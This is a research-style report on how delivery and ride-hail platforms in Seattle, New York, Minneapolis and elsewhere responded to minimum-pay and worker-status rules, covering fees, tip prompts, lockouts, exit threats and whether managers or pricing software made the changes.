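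Trip time for these deliveries runs from when the courier accepts the job until it is complete, and platforms owe nothing for the wait beforehand. The rate of $0.44 a minute comes to $26.40 an hour, which is above Seattle's minimum wage because it has to make up for the unpaid time and couriers' expenses. It does not rise when couriers wait longer, unlike the rate under New York's original formula for drivers.

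The ordinance also gives couriers a right to log in and forbids platforms from penalizing them for refusing offers. Delivery apps in New York reduced waiting by limiting log-ins, which this right largely prevents in Seattle. On the day the law took effect, DoorDash announced that couriers could start work at any time and predicted that each would wait longer and get fewer offers. *How We're Responding to Seattle's New Delivery Laws* (2024) adds that the company was ending a program that gave highly rated couriers priority on better-paid offers.

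### The $5 fee

DoorDash called its new $4.99 charge a "regulatory response fee." Uber Eats called its $5 charge a "Local Operating Fee" and told customers it helped offset the cost of regulations on delivery apps, according to GeekWire. GeekWire's reporter noticed that Uber's ordinary service fee also seemed to have gone up. Instacart added a fee as well. GeekWire reported in *Amazon won’t add new delivery fees in Seattle as new minimum wage* that Amazon did not, though the ordinance also covers its delivery drivers. Amazon's drivers work in scheduled blocks with little unpaid waiting, so the law may have raised its costs less.

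The fee was smaller than the average increase in labor cost. *Delivering Higher Pay?*, by the economists Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak, finds that average base pay for a Seattle delivery rose from $5.37 to $12.52. A $5 fee covers 70 percent of that $7.15 increase. The average includes Instacart, whose workers also shop for the groceries, so the increase for a restaurant meal was probably smaller.

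A flat fee also covers the added pay much better on some orders than on others. Before the law, half of all deliveries paid $3.50 or less. If one of these took 15 minutes and covered 2 miles, the new minimum was $8.08, an increase of at least $4.58. The fee about covered that increase or fell slightly short. On a long trip, it fell several dollars short, and the company had to get the rest from another source.

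Uber Eats also charged the fee on some orders that the law did not affect. KIRO 7 ordered from a Starbucks less than a mile away in Mill Creek, about 20 miles from downtown Seattle, and paid the $5 fee. Uber appeared to back down after complaints.

Companies routinely pass costs on to customers, and a named fee shows customers what they are paying for and whom to blame. A DoorDash manager told GeekWire that the company had no plans to change the fee, although restaurants were losing orders, and that it wanted the council to repeal the ordinance. In a statement published by the Seattle City Council (2024), council member Tammy Morales said that DoorDash and Instacart had refused to release information justifying their fees. She argued that repealing labor protections whenever companies raised fees would let those companies "extort our political process."

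Uber Eats and Instacart also stopped letting Seattle customers tip at checkout, as Uber Eats and DoorDash had done in New York a month earlier. In Seattle, DoorDash kept the option but lowered the amounts it suggested. An, Garin and Kovak consider two explanations but can't tell which is right. The companies may have removed the option to soften the effect of the fees on customers, or to turn couriers against the law by reducing their tips. If the second explanation is right, the companies would probably restore the option once they stopped hoping for repeal.

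### The attempt to cut the rates

Council President Sara Nelson sponsored a bill to lower the minimum pay to $19.97 an hour and $0.35 a mile, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle vote on delivery driver pay cut delayed*. The 20-minute, 4-mile delivery would have paid $8.06 instead of $11.76, a cut of 31 percent. Platforms would also have totaled pay over a whole pay period, according to Kroman's (2024) *Seattle City Council committee OKs wage changes for gig workers*, so a well-paid trip could have made up for a badly paid one.

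The bill did not require the companies to drop their fees. Working Washington's *Nelson’s Gig Worker Sub-Minimum Wage Proposal Fails to Deliver Lower Fees* objected that the companies could still charge whatever they liked and would not have to disclose what share of the fees went to workers. Working Washington campaigns for the ordinance, but the objection is reasonable, since the bill cut pay without guaranteeing customers anything in return.

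A committee approved the bill in May 2024. On May 28 the full council postponed its vote so it could consider amendments, according to Seattle City Council's *Vote on app-based worker pay legislation postponed* (2024). By late July DoorDash had concluded that a few council members would block a compromise. It said it had held off on further fees while the council debated, and that it was still losing money in Seattle. From August 1 it charged an extra $1.99 on some long-distance orders and set a minimum service fee of $1.99 for its subscribers, according to DoorDash's *An Update on Operations in the Seattle Market* (2024). Restaurant Business' *DoorDash slams Seattle over 'extreme' delivery regulations* reports that the company later raised service fees again.

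The ordinance remains in force. In February 2026 DoorDash asked the new mayor, Katie Wilson, and the council to reconsider it, but Wilson has campaigned for higher pay, and she praised the law in April.

### What the law did to couriers' earnings

An, Garin and Kovak used records from Gridwise, an app that gig workers use to track their earnings across platforms. The records cover perhaps a tenth of Washington State's platform drivers from August 2023 to July 2024, about half a year on each side of the start date. The economists compared couriers who had earned most of their delivery income in Seattle with couriers who had worked mainly outside King County, which includes Seattle. A statewide change in delivery work should have affected both groups.

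The main results concern the busier half of couriers, 377 in the Seattle group and 908 in the comparison group. The second column below gives the change in the Seattle group beyond any change elsewhere:

| | Seattle group before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Bonuses and later adjustments per delivery | $0.33 | +$0.92 |
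| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −16 |
| Wait between deliveries (Uber Eats and Grubhub) | 6.9 minutes | +5.4 minutes |
| Monthly earnings | $1,072 | +$28, not statistically significant |

Couriers earned a third more per delivery but made fewer deliveries, and after the first month their monthly earnings were no higher than they would have been without the law. Their hours did not clearly fall. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, the utilization rate fell by 11 percentage points, and couriers drove about a quarter of a mile farther between jobs at their own expense.

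The finding of no effect on monthly earnings is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of about $85 to a gain of about $140. The Seattle group had made only about half of its deliveries in the city before the law, so the estimates mix jobs that the ordinance covers with jobs that it doesn't. Allowing for that mix, tips on covered deliveries probably fell by roughly $3. A customer would then have paid $5 more in fees and $3 less in tips, while the courier gained about $7 in base pay and lost $3 in tips.

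The economists say this happens because anyone can join. Suppose ten couriers share 20 deliveries an hour at $10 each, so each courier makes $20 an hour. A new minimum raises pay to $14 per delivery, and higher fees reduce orders to 18 an hour. The couriers now share $252 an hour, or $25.20 each, which attracts others. Once two or three more have logged in, each courier again makes about $20 an hour but waits longer between deliveries.

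The records partly support this account. Total deliveries in Seattle fell relative to the rest of the state, and all of the decline was among couriers who had worked there before the law. Newcomers soon made most of the city's deliveries. But newcomers' deliveries grew at about the same rate as elsewhere, so the law may have kept newcomers coming to a shrinking market without attracting an unusual number of them. A large enough drop in orders could also have canceled out the raise even without newcomers.

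The less active half of couriers did not lose deliveries. Their monthly earnings rose by about $23 from $63, though this increase is not statistically significant either. Small gains spread over many occasional couriers would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

In New York, couriers' hourly earnings roughly doubled, but they lost open access to the apps. Seattle protected access but left waiting time unpaid, so when there were too many couriers, they waited longer without pay. Because couriers with accounts have a right to log in, a company that wanted to shorten the waits would probably have to approve fewer new couriers.

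### The companies' and the city's figures

DoorDash reports worse outcomes for couriers than the study does. DoorDash's *Two Years Later* (2026) says that its Seattle couriers earned over 20 percent less per hour on the app in 2024 than in 2023, and that the average wait between offers had reached about 20 minutes by September 2025, almost five times as long as two years earlier. The company says the study confirmed its view. The study also found longer waits, but it found that monthly earnings were flat. Multiplying its averages for pay per delivery and deliveries per hour gives a small increase in hourly pay, from about $20.50 to $22.90 before expenses. This calculation is rough and covers several apps, so DoorDash's own couriers may have done worse.

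Grubhub claims that its couriers waited 102 minutes between orders, up 437 percent, but many of them were probably delivering for another company in the meantime. Grubhub's *The Impact of “PayUp”* is more useful on tips, which it says fell by 26 percent even though Grubhub kept the tip prompt at checkout. In New York, tips reportedly held steady on apps that kept the prompt. In Seattle, higher fees or publicity about couriers' pay seem to have made customers less generous even where the prompt stayed. The study still finds the largest drops at Uber Eats and Instacart, which removed the prompt.

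The city's account is much more favorable. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) uses data on all couriers at the five largest companies from January 2024 to June 2025. On average, a courier account received $274.68 a week in base pay for 11.48 hours online. Subtracting $69.06 for the car and adjusting for other expenses leaves $15.98 an hour, or $19.98 with tips. The hourly figure before tips ranged from $12.09 to $25.37 across companies, mainly because their couriers waited for different lengths of time.

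The office compares the $15.98 with an earlier estimate of as little as $3.17 an hour. This makes the raise look larger than it was, because the $15.98 excludes tips, which used to make up almost half of couriers' pay, and the earlier figure appears to exclude them too. The office also doesn't count any wait of an hour or more as on-call time, so if Grubhub couriers really waited 102 minutes, none of that time would lower the city's hourly figure.

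Order figures are just as easy to misread. DoorDash said it had 30,000 fewer orders than expected in about two weeks after the law began (DoorDash's *One Month Later*). Wilson said "orders are up" in a press release from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2026), which reports growth of 3.2 percent between the first halves of 2024 and 2025. These claims can both be true because the city's data start after the law did, so they show growth from a level that may already have been depressed. DoorDash's sales per store rose about 5 percent in Seattle from January 2023 to January 2025, compared with more than 20 percent in Denver and 40 percent in Portland. The company chose the comparison cities, but the study also found a decline relative to the rest of the state.

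### Settlements with Uber Eats and Instacart

In August 2025 Uber Eats agreed to pay $15 million, nearly all of it to 16,120 workers, in the largest settlement in the history of Seattle's labor office. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025), about $13.6 million resolved claims under a separate law on pay transparency, mainly that Uber Eats had advertised a "Boost" multiplier without saying that it applied to only part of the fare. About $1.5 million concerned the minimum pay ordinance, mostly canceled orders for which couriers were still owed money. Uber denied the allegations.

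Workers kept complaining, and a year later Uber Eats settled more claims, all under the ordinance, for $4.4 million. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Nearly $4.4 Million Returned to Over 14,000 Workers for Uber Eats Violations* (2026) says the new claims involved canceled orders and some time worked inside the city. KIRO 7's *Instacart pays $150K to settle Seattle app-based worker pay violations* (2026) reports that Instacart agreed in September 2026 to pay almost $150,000 after failing to pay the minimum on orders from two Seattle restaurants near the city's northern border. New York had similar disputes with Uber Eats over cancellations and with DoorDash over the city limits. Canceled jobs and border areas may be hard to program correctly, though a second settlement over cancellations makes an innocent error at Uber Eats less likely.

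### The threat to leave Minneapolis

On March 7, 2024, the Minneapolis City Council voted to require Uber and Lyft to pay drivers at least $1.40 a mile and $0.51 a minute. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, as he had an earlier one in 2023, and the council overrode him a week later. Both companies said they would stop service on May 1, when the rates were due to take effect. Lyft planned to leave the city, and Uber planned to leave the whole metropolitan area.

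A state-commissioned study released the day after the council's first vote estimated that drivers needed $0.89 a mile and $0.49 a minute to earn the city's minimum wage after expenses. This gave the companies a good argument that the council had set pay rates higher than its own goal required. In April the council moved the start date to July 1, and the companies postponed their departure to the same date. Small competitors, including Wridz and MyWeels, prepared to take over, but they had to recruit both drivers and riders quickly.

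In May the legislature passed a statewide minimum of $1.28 a mile and $0.31 a minute and barred cities from setting their own. Governor Tim Walz signed it, and Uber and Lyft stayed. For two trips within the city, the three sets of rates give:

| | 10 miles, 20 minutes | 3 miles, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| City ordinance | $24.20 | $11.85 |
| State-commissioned study | $18.70 | $10.02 |
| State law | $19.00 | $8.49 |

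The final rates are 21 percent below the city's on the longer trip and 28 percent below on the shorter one. They are also below the study's rates when a trip averages less than about 28 miles an hour, because the state law sets a higher rate for distance and a much lower one for time. Drivers who spend their day in downtown traffic therefore got less than the study's estimate of what they needed, and drivers on the freeway got slightly more.

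### When a threat to leave is credible

Uber and Lyft had carried out such a threat before. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a ballot measure that would have replaced the city's requirement to fingerprint drivers. The companies had spent more than $8 million to support the measure, and they left two days after the vote. Other services, including a nonprofit called RideAustin, partly replaced them. A year later, the state overrode Austin's rules with its own, which did not require fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft returned.

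A company will leave a city if a rule turns its profit there into a lasting loss. Austin shows why it may also leave a profitable city. Suppose a company makes $10 million a year in a city and a new rule would reduce that to $4 million. If the rule is permanent, leaving costs the company $4 million a year, so officials can reasonably doubt the threat. But if a year's absence gets the rule repealed, the company gives up $4 million once and then makes $6 million more each year than it would have under the rule. Counting only the first five years after its return, leaving would be worthwhile even if the chance of repeal were only about 14 percent. The company may also hope to discourage other cities from passing similar rules.

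A platform's threat to leave is more believable where a state can overrule the city, as Texas did and Minnesota could. It is less believable if a strong competitor would stay and take the customers, so it mattered that Uber and Lyft announced their departure from Minneapolis together. The threat is also more believable when the market is a small part of the company's business. Deliveroo could leave Spain because it did little of its business there, while Uber and Lyft stayed in New York, a far larger market, when the city set minimum pay for drivers.

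Nobody can know whether the companies would have left Minneapolis. They postponed their departure when the council postponed the rates, which suggests that they preferred to stay, but the same was true in Austin until the vote there. Uber planned to leave the entire metropolitan area, which also made the dispute a problem for suburbs and an airport that the council did not govern, and therefore for the state.

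## Whether software or managers find the way around a rule

Platforms use software to choose who gets each job and often what it pays, and that software might respond to a rule without anyone deciding that it should. Other responses, such as threatening to leave a city, can only come from managers. The companies' own statements show that managers made most of the large changes in these cases. It is much less clear whether managers or software made the smaller adjustments that followed, such as changes to how many couriers could log in on a quiet afternoon.

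### Three explanations

Managers may choose how to respond to a rule and have engineers build the change. In that case, the change should start on a clear date, apply only in the city the rule covers, and usually come with an announcement.

A platform may also respond to a rule without anyone choosing how. It may use an optimizer, a program that keeps adjusting a setting to maximize a number such as profit. Suppose an optimizer sets how many couriers to admit each hour, and the faster deliveries from a first, second and third extra courier are worth $30, $20 and $10 to the company. The program admits all three if waiting time is unpaid, but only one if the company must pay $22 for every logged-in hour. Pay, offers or access should then change gradually, without an announcement, as the program adjusts to the new costs.

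Managers may also choose the method and let software adjust it. For example, they might decide to limit log-ins and let the program set the number allowed each hour. In that case, an announced change should come first, followed by many unannounced ones.

These signs can mislead. An optimizer can also produce a sudden change that stops at the city line if someone enters a new labor cost for New York. Managers can also act secretly. Uber built software called Greyball to avoid inspectors and used it in secret for three years before The New York Times exposed it (Vanian, *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program*, 2017). Portland, Oregon, found that the company had used Greyball to keep 16 officials from booking rides while it operated there without permits, according to Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017).

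A more useful question is therefore whether an optimizer could have made the change. An optimizer can adjust only the settings engineers have given it, so it might lower a suggested tip, but it would not draft a contract or write to drivers about a new regulation.

### What the companies announced

DoorDash (2023) announced on December 4, the day New York began enforcing its pay rule for couriers, that it was moving the tip option to after checkout. It blamed the city's "ill-conceived, extreme minimum pay rate" and said it was making the change because it would have to raise fees. It also paused a program in the city that gave highly rated couriers priority for better-paid orders. DoorDash had told some couriers about the changes in advance and asked for their feedback. It had warned as early as June that it would have to charge more per order or reduce service, according to ABC News' *DoorDash,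 delivery apps remove tipping prompt at checkout in NYC*.

Uber Eats announced its own change to tipping the same day, Fox 5 NY reported in *Uber Eats, DoorDash remove tipping during checkout for NYC customers*. DoorDash customers could tip once they had paid and a courier had the order, while Uber Eats customers had to wait until the food arrived, according to The City (2023). Grubhub kept its checkout prompt, so the rule did not require one particular design.

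When the city accused DoorDash of hiding the tip option, DoorDash replied in *Myth vs. Fact* (2026) that one can't "blow the whistle on something that was announced in a press release." By then it had joined Uber in suing to overturn the law that would bring the prompt back, as it explained in *What Affordability Crisis?* (2025). Even if the idea for the new screen first came from software tests, managers clearly knew about it and wanted to keep it.

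Uber was just as open about its first limits on New York drivers. In *Important changes to driving in New York City*, an undated notice apparently from August 2019, Uber told drivers to reserve their hours for the following week. It hoped this would "help increase our utilization score" and so keep fares down. Drivers online outside the city could stay online.

In September Uber (2019) published a second notice under the same title, explaining when drivers could log in. Drivers with at least 425 trips in the previous month and a rating of 4.8 could log in whenever they liked. The others could start reserving hours on Wednesday, Thursday or Friday, depending on their trips and ratings. Any places left over went to whoever logged in first, and the number of places depended on rider demand in that area at that time. Managers had decided to limit access and had chosen which drivers to favor,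 while software presumably counted the riders and closed the app to drivers without a place.

Uber also urged drivers to complain to their elected officials about the regulations, so it had good reason to say that the rules left it no choice. The notices are therefore strong evidence that managers chose the limits, but they do little to show that the rules forced them to. Uber made the same argument in its 2025 comments to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), saying the pay formula had "necessitated" the later lockouts. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025), TLC chair David Do said the lockouts were mainly meant to inflate the utilization rate and avoid paying drivers. Uber and Do disagree about the motive, but both describe the lockouts as something the company decided to do.

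Optimizing software has even less chance of finding a way around worker-status rules. Uber cited the new law when it redesigned its California app, Glovo's technology staff spent months building free log-in, and Deliveroo rewrote its riders' contract shortly before a hearing. The companies made these changes to persuade courts and inspectors, and a program that learns from orders and costs gets no feedback from a court until years later, if at all.

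The known cases probably make deliberate choices by managers look more common than they are, because reporters can easily find a press release but might never learn of a slow decline in the offers some couriers receive.

### Limits that software could tighten

Log-in limits are the change most likely to have happened automatically, because some delivery apps had them before New York's pay rule. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2022) reported that Grubhub, DoorDash and Relay already restricted access at certain times, which the industry calls gating, and expected them to do so more often once they had to pay for waiting time. Uber did not use gating but "may choose to start," DCWP wrote. If software already set the limits at the other three companies, it could have tightened them without a new decision when idle couriers became more expensive. Someone at Uber would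 first have had to introduce the limits.

Couriers' on-call time kept falling for a year after the rule took effect, which fits either explanation. Software could have been tightening the limits gradually, or managers could have made several abrupt changes that look gradual in a quarterly average. DoorDash made one such change to its availability rules in March 2024, just before a regulatory deadline.

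Uber's and Lyft's managers bargained with the city over the 2024 lockouts, so they evidently had some control over them. In the resulting agreement, Lyft promised to raise its utilization rate to 50 percent, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and utilization rates in the for-hire vehicle industry* (2024). A company could easily give an optimizer that numerical target and let it choose whom to lock out and when.

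Some lockouts may have been mistakes. Bloomberg found that Uber had shut drivers out during hours when it had guaranteed them access. That would be an odd policy to choose, because drivers would stop trusting the guarantee. DoorDash blamed software bugs for many of its underpayments. But a company has an interest in calling the result an accident, whether it came from a bug or from an optimizer that found a cheaper option.

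### Pay that varies by worker

Software can set pay more freely for individual jobs. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the law professor Veena Dubal (2023) argues that platforms use data about workers' behavior to pay people different hourly rates for the same work. She writes, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination in the Gig Economy*, that a worker's pay may be as little as the system estimates that worker will accept. Kala (2025) compares this to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most that customer is willing to pay.

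If Dubal is right, a minimum pay rule could lead to gradual, unannounced changes in pay. Software could lower offers toward the minimum for workers who usually accept low pay and keep them higher for more selective workers. Employee status would not necessarily prevent this. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* points out that an employer could still personalize any pay above the minimum wage.

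One objection to Dubal's argument is that pay also varies with demand. A ride from a crowded stadium may pay more than an equally long ride from a quiet suburb, regardless of who drives. Dubal draws on legal analysis and interviews, but workers can describe how unpredictable their pay is without knowing what caused a particular offer.

Two brothers who drive for Uber tried to rule out local demand as the cause of differences in pay by opening their apps in the same room at the same time. The app offered one of them slightly more for nearly identical jobs, according to WFDD (2023). Local demand can hardly explain that difference, but the evidence is a single video, and the difference could have come from a random pricing test or a small difference between the jobs.

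Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used much more data in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. British law lets people request the personal data a company holds on them. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers obtain such data, to collect Uber's records for 258 UK drivers and more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

Uber used to pay these drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed 25 percent of the fare. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic" pricing in London, which now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. The researchers compared the year before with the year after, adjusting pay for inflation. The share of busy time in the table follows from their two pay figures:

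| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per logged-in hour | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour on trips or driving to pickups | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Share of logged-in time on trips or driving to pickups | 60% | 53% |
| Uber's average cut | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% |

Pay fell 14 percent per logged-in hour but only 3 percent per busy hour, so longer waits account for about four fifths of the decline. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people, which is a decision about access rather than the price of a trip. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

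Uber says its average cut has remained stable, and the researchers found the same. But Uber now takes a larger percentage of expensive fares, so its share of total fares can rise even if its average percentage per trip doesn't. If Uber takes 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 percent. The researchers estimate that Uber's revenue after driver pay rose from £8.47 per working hour between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change, though the comparison is imperfect because the earlier period includes the pandemic.

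Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers. The drivers were volunteers, who may have had more problems with Uber than most. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. Uber might reward that behavior, but drivers who accept more trips would also spend less time waiting, which could also explain their pay.

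The researchers also tested whether one year's trips could predict the next year's pay. A model trained on 2021 data explained 84 percent of the variation in 2022 pay. A model trained on 2022 data failed completely at predicting 2023 pay, but one trained on 2023 data explained 89 percent of the variation in 2024. This looks more like a single switch to a new system than gradual change over several years. But the break may be partly an artifact of the data, because a fare field in Uber's records changed meaning during 2022 and changed back in 2023. Data from as far back as 2017 also predicted 2023 pay fairly well, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless.

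Uber's managers chose dynamic pricing, and its software now sets each price. In a 2024 call with investors, the company's chief executive described the goal as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver." He said Uber would use drivers' preferences and behavior to target trips. That could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, but it could also mean offering less money to drivers who rarely refuse trips. The UK change shows that software can personalize pay, but because it was not a response to a pay rule, it does not show that software does so to get around a minimum.

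### Records that would settle the question

Outsiders can see what the app does but not what Uber or DoorDash has set it to maximize. Uber forbids its UK drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Companies must now report their reasons for lockouts to New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission, but those reasons don't show whether a person or a program made the choice.

Four kinds of records would help most:

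- a dated history of the settings that control pay, offers and access, with the name of whoever approved each change
- the number that the software maximizes and the costs it takes into account, before and after the rule
- the results of any tests the company ran before changing its app
- every job offer, including declined ones, in the regulated city and in a similar city elsewhere

Companies can disclose part of how their software works. IBM settled a dispute with a union in Japan by agreeing to reveal the 40 categories of data that its pay software uses, according to Fordham Law News. A similar list from a labor platform would show whether its software uses a driver's past refusals, but not how much weight it gives them.

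Software is in one way easier to investigate than managers. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, an essay on civil rights law, Kim and Eisler (2026) point out that investigators can reproduce an algorithm's outputs and measure its biases under controlled conditions. An auditor could run the same day's orders through a platform's software twice, once with the old labor costs and once with the new ones. If the second run locked out more couriers and nothing else had changed, the software could have tightened the limits on its own. The auditor would still need internal messages to show whether the people who entered the new costs knew what would happen.

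## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Platforms usually responded to a rule much faster than regulators produced the next one, whether managers or software chose the response. Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tip prompt in their New York apps the week the pay rule took effect, and the city took almost 26 months to bring it back. The table gives the sequence for each main case. Its last column shows how much of the intended gain workers kept, or the closest available figure where nobody has measured that share.

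| Rule and what it fixed | What it left open | Response | Delay | Patch | Response to the patch | What workers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York drivers, 2019: pay per trip | Who may log in | Lockouts | Months in 2019; 14 months after the 2023 update | August 2025: notice and 16 hours of access | Not yet clear | Unknown |
| New York couriers, 2023: pay for logged-in time | Who may log in | Scheduled shifts | Under five months | None for temporary lockouts | – | After a year, 117% more per hour and 22% more in total |
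| Same rule: tips don't count toward pay | Where the tip prompt appears | Tip prompt after checkout | Same week | January 2026: prompt by checkout | Low suggested tips | 36% of the added pay per delivery in 2024, about 70% now |
| California, 2020: test for employee status | App design | Redesign | A month early | None; courts rejected the redesign | Proposition 22 | A pay guarantee without employee status |
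| Spain, 2021: presumption of employment | App design | Free log-in at Glovo | Same month | Larger claims and possible prison terms | Glovo hired couriers | Almost nothing until 2025, then employment |
| Britain, existing law: rights for "workers" | Contract terms | Substitution clause | Six months after the union's request | October 2026: right-to-work checks | Too recent | No union recognition |
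| Seattle, 2024: pay per job and a right to log in | Customer fees, unpaid waiting | $5 fee | Same month | None | – | No clear gain in monthly earnings |
| Minneapolis, 2024: pay per mile and minute | Presence in the market | Threat to leave | Before the start date | None; the state set lower rates | – | 72% to 79% of the city's rates on two sample trips |

Platforms could reduce workers' gains from a pay rule but rarely eliminate them, because the minimum still applied to every hour or trip the rule covered. Employment status is closer to all or nothing. Uber's exemption in California and Deliveroo's win in Britain each left workers with none of what they had sought, but when Glovo stopped resisting in Spain, its couriers got employee status and everything that came with it.

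### Four kinds of response

These responses fall into four kinds, though critics often call all of them evasion. A platform can adapt by changing something so that the rule costs it less. It can pay the cost and pass it on to customers. It can break the rule, or fight it through a lawsuit, lobbying or a ballot measure.

After New York adopted its courier pay rule in 2023, Uber Eats moved the tip prompt, raised fees, failed to pay for some canceled trips and sued the city together with DoorDash and Grubhub. The companies and the city settled that suit in 2025, according to FOX 5 NY's *Instacart sues NYC over new worker pay laws*.

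A pay rule can still work when apps pass its cost on to customers, because workers still get the money. But customers may then tip less, as they did on New York's grocery apps. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, after the minimum began to apply to those apps, customer fees rose 63 percent, tips fell 39 percent and workers' total earnings rose 17 percent, according to a city report described in Streetsblog NYC's *'Really Precarious'* (2026). The law required a tip option at checkout throughout the second quarter of 2026, so a hidden prompt probably didn't cause the drop. Higher fees are a better explanation, though low suggested tips may have contributed.

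Grocery apps also adapted. Instacart had warned that the law would force it to schedule shoppers in advance and that up to 40 percent of them could lose the chance to earn. The number of workers making trips fell by about 14 percent. But that comparison ends in June, and Instacart's *New York City's Grocery Delivery Law Is Prompting Major Changes* announces stricter limits starting July 1, when the company had to begin paying for on-call time.

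Breaking the rule is a matter for enforcement. *Mamdani Secures a Multimillion-Dollar Settlement Over Delivery Worker Wage Theft* (Bhat, 2026) reports that the city's settlement over canceled orders covered Uber Eats, HungryPanda and Fantuan and came to $5.2 million. All three companies had made the same omission. They may have faced the same temptation or programming problem, but the rule already covered canceled orders and did not need to be changed.

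### The suits over deactivation

In 2026 the companies challenged two New York laws on deactivation, the industry's word for permanently removing a worker from an app. Local Law 52, which covers Uber and Lyft drivers, requires 14 days' notice except for "egregious misconduct," and the companies might have to take back drivers they removed without notice since 2019, according to CNA's *Uber, Lyft win court block on NYC law requiring notice*.

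Judge Gregory Woods blocked the law on July 21, a week before it was to take effect. He found that it severely impaired the companies' contracts to benefit a narrow class of drivers. Legal Newsline's *NYC blocked from looking over Uber's, Lyft's shoulders* reports that Uber removes about 1 percent of its drivers a year and that the city could not show how many of those removals were wrongful. The judge also faulted the city council for ignoring passenger and pedestrian safety. The city's budget office had expected about 2,000 claims a year, costing $23 million in total, or $11,500 per claim.

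Local Law 34 gives couriers similar protection from January 2027. Uber, Amazon and Instacart sued on October 28, claiming that the law violates free speech, due process and the Constitution's protection of contracts. Infobae's *Uber, Amazon e Instacart demandaron a Nueva York para frenar la ley* (2026) reports that the companies said deactivations are relatively rare and almost always related to safety or fraud. They also argued that explaining a removal could expose the customer who complained or teach a dishonest courier how to avoid detection.

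Those are serious concerns, but the city has better evidence here than it had for drivers. Instacart removed about 5 percent of its workers in the past year and Amazon about 2.9 percent (Lebowitz, 2026). Both rates are well above Uber's 1 percent for drivers. Uber Eats has also agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 couriers it removed over canceled orders, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all removals concern safety or fraud. The city asked the court to uphold the law on November 23 (Chiem, 2026).

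The companies have a mixed record in such challenges, though Council Member Sandy Nurse told Lebowitz that they ultimately lose. Federal judges refused to block the tipping and grocery-pay laws, according to Mondaq's *Courts Decline To Halt NYC Delivery Worker Amendments*, but Woods blocked the driver law and an appeals court struck down the law on sharing customer data. Even a failed suit can benefit the companies by delaying a rule, as the 2023 case did when it helped postpone couriers' minimum pay until December of that year.

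### Was the response the nearest one available?

The claim that a company chose the nearest unblocked strategy is hard to test if any response can be called near after the fact. A usable test compares the response with the other lawful options the company had at the time. The nearest option changes the fewest parts of the platform, needs the least engineering and saves the same cost as the conduct the rule ended. If one option is simpler and another saves more, the test can't clearly show which is nearer.

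Deliveroo's substitution clause passes the test most easily. The company kept the savings from using self-employed riders by changing a contract, which was probably the smallest change that would have worked, and it left its system for assigning orders alone.

The tip prompt in New York also passes this test. Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the prompt to after checkout, and customers' tips fell by about as much as fees rose. Lowering the suggested tip would have been an even smaller change, but it would probably have saved less. Once the city required a prompt at checkout, the companies did lower their suggestions. Aboubacar Ki, a courier, told Streetsblog NYC's *On The Road* (2026) that apps were showing options of 0, 2 and 3 percent ahead of the required 10. John Horton, DoorDash's head of public policy for North America, rejects the idea that the original move was a trick. Tipping after checkout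 "isn't novel or nefarious," he said in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026). People do often tip after a service, but a company can still adopt a familiar practice because it is the closest substitute for what a rule forbids.

Uber first stopped signing up new drivers, which was simpler, but a hiring freeze reduces idle time only as existing drivers leave. It then began locking drivers out of the app. Both measures restricted access to the app, but the lockouts reduced idle time immediately.

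New York's delivery apps first cut waiting time just enough to meet the 53 percent floor. They then kept cutting it, apparently because paying for every logged-in hour had become cheaper.

Glovo rebuilt its app, which took more engineering than Uber Eats's decision to move its couriers to subcontractors. But the subcontractors had to pay employment costs, at least on paper, so Glovo's approach preserved more of the savings from not employing couriers.

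California and Minneapolis do not fit the idea well. In California, Uber's redesign changed many features at once, and the ballot measure that followed was far more than a small change to the app. In Minneapolis, Uber and Lyft threatened to leave the market entirely. Seattle's $5 fee was easy to program, but it moved the cost to customers and did not bring back cheap labor. Couriers there already had a right to log in, which ruled out the nearest option of limiting their access to the app.

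### Cases that count against a general law

Platforms do not always take the most direct way around a rule. Grubhub did not move its tip prompt, even though it faced the same rule in the same week as its rivals and they had shown how to do it. Amazon likewise added no fee in Seattle, though its unusual scheduling may have left it with less added cost to recover.

Just Eat already employed couriers in Spain and supported the Rider Law, which threatened its competitors' cheaper model. A company that already pays for compliance can profit from a rule that makes its competitors pay too, so the pursuit of profit can also lead a company to support regulation. Just Eat doesn't consistently favor direct employment, however, and is ending the practice in Poland.

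Glovo's hiring is a different kind of exception, because the company found a way around the law but gave it up when the legal risk grew too large. New York's couriers ended up better off even though the apps used two effective countermeasures at once, so an adaptation can succeed for the company without canceling the rule's effect.

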